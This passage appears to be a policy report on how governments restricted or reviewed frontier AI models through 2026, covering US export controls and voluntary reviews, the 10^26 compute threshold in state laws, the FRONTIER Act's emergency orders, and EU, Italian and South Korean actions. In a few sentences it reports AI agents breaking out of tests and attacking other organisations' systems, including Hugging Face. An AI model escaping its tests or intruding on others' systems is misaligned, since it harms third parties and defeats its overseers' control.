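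Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, the framework restricts a company's internal use of its model. The June directive did this only for foreign employees. But the executive order calls for protection against insider risk while the government has access, so the limit might apply to government employees instead.

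The framework does not cover open models and places no restrictions on them once they are public. Their developers avoid a review, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The framework also excludes the open models that worry Washington most, which come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly have covered those anyway.

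Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the reviews. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Semafor also reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

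Secrecy also makes the framework less useful as a template, because legislators in other countries or American states cannot copy a definition they have not seen. Companies that go through the reviews will still learn what officials expect, so the framework could become established practice among a few large developers even if nobody else adopts it.

The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release review results. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the testing as voluntary and run by the NSA.

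Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, was publishing less. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the security of certain AI systems. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish, cites two former officials who said a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more money and influence, as some observers hope, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a request to a developer is based on a technical finding or a political preference.

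### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the finished framework. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted the model for review, and he called the process "productive". In the remarks CBS News reported, he did not say how long officials had the model or whether they had asked for changes.

OpenAI also restricted Astra under its own rules. It had classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its internal safety framework. It began a limited release on 3 September, according to AFP, and said wider access would follow within days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. A developer worried about misuse, lawsuits or its reputation might impose such limits without a government request, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. Officials may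 have influenced the choice of testers, but Altman's comments do not establish that.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, according to Business Today. Google may have done this because of a government request, its own caution or a shortage of computing capacity, so the restriction alone is not evidence of a precedent in government practice.

| Model | Who limited or reviewed it | Basis | Length | Public evidence |
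|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department ordered a restriction | Export-control law | 18 days | The letter and Anthropic's statements |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited access after a White House request | Informal agreement | 13 days | OpenAI's statement and press reports |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Government had access before release | Voluntary | Unknown | Google's statement |
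| GPT-6 Astra | Government reviewed it; OpenAI limited cyber functions | Voluntary review and company rules | Unknown | Altman's remarks and OpenAI's statements |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google restricted initial access | Unclear | Unclear | Google's announcement |

The public record contains less information about what officials asked for after GPT-5.6. They may have asked for less, or companies may have learned to settle matters before outsiders noticed.

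### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement under which companies police their own technology. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

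None of these milestones gives the government a right to examine a model or delay its release. The Accord relies more on auditors that the companies hire themselves. OpenAI linked the Accord to agreements signed on 16 November with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Their first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even with fuller access, the assessors could not stop a launch.

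The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, may matter more for future restrictions. Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said it had 120 days to report on AI's risks and recommend what the government should do. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), it will look for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Export-control law is one of those authorities, so the group could recommend using it again without going to Congress.

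Clayton has given little sign that he wants to. He rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and said consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Super Intelligence Force's other leaders include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic, but not Lutnick. When Trump announced the group, he had not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, so for now it does not change who decides on a release.

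### Repeated, replaced or abandoned?

Based on public evidence up to early December 2026, informal requests and voluntary reviews have replaced the June directive. GPT-5.6 was a similar enough case to test whether officials would repeat the directive, and they chose a different measure. This is some evidence that the directive did not set a precedent in practice for export controls on remote access, but it is only one case.

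Officials reused the idea of a trusted-partner list, with one for Mythos 5 and another for GPT-5.6 on the same day. They probably did not get the idea from the directive, because Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, and the executive order had provided for jointly chosen partners before Fable 5 went on sale. The government seems to have adopted a private company's precaution and taken a larger part in choosing who was on the list. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* describes the GPT-5.6 partners as American companies and organisations that the White House had approved, much like the institutions on the Mythos 5 list.

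The directive may still have made developers more willing to agree. Nobody can measure that effect from cases where they cooperated, because they might have cooperated anyway. A public refusal would be more informative. If the Commerce Department responded with another letter, the June directive would start to look like part of a regular practice. If officials let the model go on sale, the next developer would have less reason to treat a request as an order.

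## Which early choices have been written into laws and regulations?

Officials can drop an informal practice without telling anyone, but a number or a power in a statute stays there until legislators vote to change it. At least one choice from 2023 is now in American law on frontier models. State legislators adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations even after President Trump had revoked the order it came from. No statute or published regulation copies the June directive, although it may have influenced a bill in Congress.

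### The 10²⁶ threshold

The computation threshold comes from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023). The order required companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" to tell the government about their training plans, their security for model weights and the results of their safety tests. It defined such a model mainly by dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Computation is a practical stand-in for those abilities because a developer can calculate it before training, when the model's abilities are still uncertain.

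By a common estimate, training a model takes six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 10²⁶. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days.

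The order gives no reason for setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The most likely reason is that no known model had been trained with that much computation, so the threshold would apply to the next generation without burdening products already on sale. Outside researchers estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about a fifth as much. The order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

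Biden's officials meant these numbers to be temporary. The order required the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the 10²⁶ threshold applied only until the department defined them. In 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule with the same threshold but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

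California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to be able to shut these models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Despite Newsom's earlier objection, the new law also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, but it places much lighter duties on developers.

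| Text | What a model above 10²⁶ triggers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Reports to the Commerce Department | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | A safety plan and a shutdown capability | Newsom vetoed it |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | A licence to export closed model weights | BIS never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026 |
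| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety information and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Similar duties to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Published safety and child-protection plans | Failed after the White House opposed it |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Similar duties, plus outside audits | The legislature passed it |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (2026) | Similar duties, plus possible emergency orders | In committee |

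The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". Biden's order contains the same phrase. It is very unlikely that two sets of drafters chose the same number and wording independently.

The federal drafters probably took the phrase from the states. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that their first version, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, closely followed the laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, it was "probably not a coincidence" that the draft appeared soon after Illinois passed its bill.

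California's SB 53, in the text reproduced by CounselStack, defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a developer's activities "will materially contribute to" more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The June draft had the same figures but different wording. The July bill uses California's wording and adds the states' condition that the harm must come from a single incident.

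If Congress passed the bill, it would also override the state laws it borrows from. States could no longer impose their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the bill would override. Her office had said that the June draft "federalized" these laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) could not establish how this differed from pre-emption.

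### Why legislators kept the number

Legislators copied the 10²⁶ compute threshold but changed many other provisions. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The June federal draft defined a large developer by $500 million in annual revenue. Within weeks, the July bill replaced that with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in spending on AI development, both over three years, but kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

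Legislators reuse the same threshold partly because of coordination, one of Arthur's conditions for increasing returns. Once one large state uses a number, a legislator who picks a different one has to defend that choice. The threshold also faced little opposition at first because it covered almost no developers. By the time several had exceeded it, companies were used to it.

The threshold may also have lasted because drafters had no better public measure. But it can miss capable models, a serious weakness that Newsom identified in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 37 billion of its weights for each one. By the usual estimate, that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, yet V3 competed with leading American models when it appeared.

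The FRONTIER Act would make this weakness hard to fix. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law. California's approach is more flexible in theory, since state officials must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

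The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order. A developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Biden's order used compute as a proxy for capability, which the classified test in the executive order of 2 June 2026 assesses more directly. But developers have to ask the government whether a model meets that test, whereas they can calculate for themselves whether it exceeds a public compute threshold.

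### The power to order a model off the market

Six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its main authors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending.

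The harm must involve help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades human control. An order could cover a model's development, its release or the company's internal use. It could apply only to certain people or channels of access, so a Secretary could block foreign users again.

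The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too urgent to do so. The order must describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.

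A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift an order once its conditions are met or the danger has passed. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million per violation for each day the violation continues. A person who deliberately violates one could go to prison for up to ten years.

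A developer would have 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and would have to share the information behind the order and bear the burden of justifying it. Courts could set aside a final order as arbitrary or unlawful, which they can't do with export controls under ECRA. Until there was a final order, however, they could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June controls did, could therefore end before any judge looked at the evidence. The Secretary would not have to publish the order, though Congress would receive a copy within three days.

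It is doubtful whether the Fable 5 bypass would have met the bill's test. The Secretary would have had to connect a handful of software flaws and one demonstration of an exploit to a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same, would succeed under the bill. The company could argue that help available from rival models is already public, but the bill's exception for publicly accessible information applies only when the source is something "other than a foundation model". This suggests that the drafters did not want developers to excuse themselves by pointing to each other's models.

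The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that officials would learn about many more incidents than they could act on. A developer would have to report a loss of control even if it caused no damage, but an emergency order requires a catastrophic risk. This threshold limits the Secretary's discretion but also makes some early interventions impossible.

The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use a more general law unless that law referred to Section 8, and a developer could sue over any order that broke this rule. A second letter like the one of 12 June would be unlawful if officials sent it because of such a risk. They might still give a different reason, such as the military-intelligence risk that Lutnick cited, and a court would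 have to decide whether that was really a catastrophic risk.

### Did the June directive influence the bill?

The timing makes it plausible that the directive influenced the July bill. The discussion draft has a print date of 2 June, ten days before the directive, and its table of contents lists no section on emergency orders. The July bill has an emergency section of about sixteen pages.

Two of the bill's sponsors, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, had meanwhile joined two other signatories in questioning Lutnick about the directive in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Several of their questions correspond to duties in the bill.

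| Question to Lutnick, 18 June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|
| What is the factual basis for the risk? | A final order must include a written factual basis |
| Did Anthropic get a chance to fix the problem? | The developer gets notice and a chance to fix it, unless the danger is too urgent |
| What technical evaluations support the decision? | The Secretary must apply any published methods before making a finding |
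| What are the criteria for lifting the restriction? | Every order must state them |
| Who decides whether access returns? | The Secretary of Commerce |

This evidence is circumstantial. No drafter is known to have publicly credited the directive, and the sponsors' section-by-section summary doesn't mention it. Any lawyer writing an emergency power would consider notice, evidence and an end date.

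The drafters also had other sources. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive published an open letter calling for government regulation to block unsafe releases shortly before the company released Fable 5. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that in 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing before release. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but this probably came too late to explain such a long clause, because the bill's text is dated 22 July.

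If the directive influenced the bill, it was partly as an example of what to avoid. The bill would give the Commerce Secretary a clearer power than Lutnick had in June, but it would also set deadlines, require reasons, and forbid the shortcut he took.

### Rival bills and the new Congress

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had also signed the June letter, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would give the kill-switch power to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch'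 bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Both articles connect the bill to the cyber incident OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier, not to the June directive.

Some lawmakers want to go further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning the release of "superintelligence" and pausing advanced development until Congress creates a safety agency. Senator Mark Warner has proposed government testing led by NIST and a ban on software designed to bypass safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

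*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress from January 2027, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These majorities make a frontier-AI law more likely but don't guarantee one. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump might also veto a law, since he has promised never to "stifle" AI and the FRONTIER Act would restrict his own powers. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

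The bill had not left committee by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will expire with the current Congress unless members pass it first. Trahan is rewriting it. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The report does not mention the emergency-order clause, so it is unclear whether that clause will change.

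Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November and will be able to argue for California's definitions in Congress. He has called for federal transparency rules and independently verified safety standards.

### The control on model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations into export law through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least that much computation, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. According to the GAO, Congress's audit agency, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule.

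The rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. It had moved an older licence requirement for advanced chips to a different section, and companies were unsure whether that requirement still applied, so they asked BIS. BIS told them it did, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

BIS finally removed the control on weights in an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept a few other parts of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

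The same number therefore lasted in state law but disappeared from export law. Industry and allied governments had opposed the Diffusion Rule from the start. BIS abandoned it two days before the main deadline, so few companies had reason to defend the weight control or build their business around it. California's law, by contrast, mostly required developers to publish and report on safety work that many were already doing.

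### Controlling chips by who rents them

The November rule restricts chips according to who uses their computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies covered by the rule. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS had used the same headquarters test in its chip controls of November 2023, so this is a case of one export rule serving as a template for another.

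"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To find a chip's score, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

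The limit is therefore roughly 750 H100s, in one data centre or in several that share work as a single system. That is small by current standards. Even at full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, that many H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. So the rule affects companies that rent enough computing power to run models or train modest ones, long before they could train a model that counts as "frontier" under American laws.

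BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies and others from using data centres in third countries to get around controls on chip shipments. Unusually, it also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The announcement came during a political row over Nvidia's chip sales to China. That row and the older worry about rented chips explain the rule better than the June directive does.

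The drafters controlled remote access by regulating the hardware. A company needs a licence when chips cross a border, change hands or are put to a new use, so the government did not have to treat a customer's remote use as an export. Lutnick had treated it as one in June, but officials passed up an obvious opportunity to write his reading into the regulations.

One provision comes closer to controlling the service by requiring data centres that already supply significant computing power to these companies to get a licence within 90 days to continue, or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call some of the rule's statements about the legality of past remote access "contestable". In Congress, a revised chip bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Leaders of both parties in the House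 support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

None of these measures directly covers foreign customers who send questions to an American company's model. Now that the control on model weights is gone, the control list has no entry written for frontier models, though BIS can still send a developer an is-informed letter. A company that wants to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese customer can look up the limit, but it has no comparable rule to consult if it wants to sell that customer answers from a frontier model.

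## How have other democracies restricted access to AI systems?

On 30 March 2023, three years before the June directive, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after changing how it handled data. Other democracies have since stopped or threatened to stop AI services, mostly under privacy law. The European Union now also has a law that lets it take a general-purpose model off the market, but it has not yet done so.

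### Italy's ChatGPT order

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry and also found that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting it to train its models, and did not check users' ages.

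The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so a ban on processing effectively bans the service. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain itself.

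The Garante's president signed the order alone as a matter of urgency, and the full board ratified it nine days later. In a message quoted by Benedetto (2023), the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the order gave no reason why the matter was too urgent for the board to meet first.

The board met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April to get the ban suspended. It had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, and correct or delete false information about them. It also had to ask users in Italy for their age. The other two conditions, an information campaign in the Italian media and a plan for stricter age checks, had later deadlines. ChatGPT came back on 28 April with changes, including a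 new opt-out form, described in IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

None of the conditions concerned dangerous capabilities such as finding software flaws. The case showed that a regulator could stop a popular AI service within hours and negotiate its return, but it did not produce a method for judging whether a model was too dangerous to release.

### The fine and the court

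In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It said the company had failed to report the data breach, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, and had not run the information campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023. OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it on 18 March 2026.

The judge decided the case on jurisdiction alone. A company based in one EU country normally answers to that country's data-protection authority for its activities across the EU. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base on 15 February 2024, when the Italian proceedings were already under way. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, but the judge held that it should have handed the case to Ireland. According to PPC Land, the legal scholars Theodore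 Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

The court did not review the 2023 ban either, so the case set no legal precedent on whether a privacy authority may shut down a chatbot. But the ruling on jurisdiction makes it harder for Italy to impose another ban on OpenAI. The Garante would now have to leave the matter to Ireland's regulator or use the GDPR's urgency procedure, under which national measures last at most three months.

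The order's most lasting effect may have been on cooperation between regulators. Two weeks after the order, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT. In May 2024 the task force published preliminary views on how the GDPR applies to training data, accuracy and transparency. It said companies could not excuse a violation by calling compliance technically impossible. In February 2025, when regulators were already dealing with a new chatbot, the board widened the task force's remit to AI in general and decided to create a quick-response team for urgent cases.

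### Did the ChatGPT case supply the method for DeepSeek?

DeepSeek released a chatbot in January 2025 that soon topped app-store charts. The Garante asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

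The Garante used the same legal power as it had against ChatGPT, again urgently and against a company with no base in the EU. Any practice precedent here predates the ChatGPT order, which was the best-known use of this power. The Garante had already used it against the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, and against TikTok in 2021, after the death of a ten-year-old girl.

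The outcome also depended on how the company responded. OpenAI offered to cooperate within days and negotiated its return, while DeepSeek denied that the Garante had authority over it, leaving no basis for negotiation.

South Korea took a softer approach. Its Personal Information Protection Commission asked DeepSeek about its data practices and recommended that it suspend its app. DeepSeek agreed, admitting that it had partly neglected Korean law. From 15 February 2025, new users in South Korea could not download the app, but existing users could keep using it and the website stayed open. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks.

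South Korea's earlier treatment of OpenAI suggests that it did not simply copy Italy when it restricted DeepSeek. The ChatGPT breach of March 2023 exposed the data of 687 people in South Korea, but the commission left ChatGPT running and fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for reporting the breach late. If South Korea had been following Italy's order, we would expect it to have restricted ChatGPT too. Concern about data going to China is a simpler explanation for the tougher treatment of DeepSeek.

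Other governments chose different measures from Italy's. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Italy's method therefore seems to have set a precedent mainly for its own regulator, the Garante.

### How the EU can restrict a model

Regulators can use privacy law against a dangerous model only if it also involves misuse of personal data. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates general-purpose models directly, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The rules are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control.

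| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and explanations | Several rounds since August |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or through independent experts | None |
| Corrective measures | Require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk | None |
| Market restriction | Require a developer to limit, withdraw or recall a model | None |
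| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission does not have to take every step in order. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a developer can face a fine just for ignoring an information request or obstructing an evaluation. For a company with €40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk, but its clause on market restrictions has no such condition. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the start of these powers as the end of a grace period.

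The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler is probably the better source because his firm represents model developers. In some requests, the Office asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

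The AI Office then turned to that summer's incidents, in which agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the news became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

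On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that it still had no overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission always starts by requesting information but could also open investigations.

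Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission could argue that a model already on sale stays within the Act's scope when its developer tests it again. But that argument would not apply to a model the developer had never released.

The AI Office may also not be ready for the next step. In late November it was still looking for experts to advise it on evaluations, using the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Earlier in the year, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The Commission announced 38 more staff for the office just before enforcement began, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Three campaign groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell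 have urged EU leaders to go on to use evaluations, market removal and fines. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they also want officials to check what developers claim about their own models.

The EU has been quicker to restrict a type of use. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Legislators added the ban to the AI Act itself through an amending law. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so companies had four months to prepare.

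### Testing without a power to block

Britain has more experience testing frontier models than the EU but less power over them. Its AI Security Institute examines models before and after release, usually by agreement with the developer. No statute lets the institute delay or block a model, and when the government founded it in 2023, ministers said it was not a regulator. If the institute finds a serious danger, it can tell the developer and ministers, or publish its findings. In 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful models but has not passed any.

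British regulators can still stop some AI services under other laws. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British counterpart of the Garante, warned the social-media company Snap that it might have to stop offering its chatbot, My AI, because Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks. The warning was preliminary, so Snap could respond before the office made a final decision. Snap revised its assessment, and the office closed the case in May 2024 without stopping the service.

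South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. Its implementing decree uses the same threshold as American state laws, 10²⁶ operations. The minister can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it, but the Act has no separate procedure for withdrawing a model that follows the rules and still turns out to be dangerous. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so a large developer would have more reason to fear bad publicity. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

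### How allies reacted to losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5

These governments could restrict American models at home, but they could not stop Washington when its June directive cut off access to American models. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He said the shutdown further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers.

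AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians from rival parties agreed, among them Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, British and Canadian figures also described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure.

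Governments first asked for access. *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, and that European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but the US government made no commitment. After the Commerce Department lifted the controls, Regnier said the EU hoped to step up talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos and could meanwhile use an OpenAI security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also quotes him as saying the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The EU was therefore asking for access to American models while insisting on its right to restrict them.

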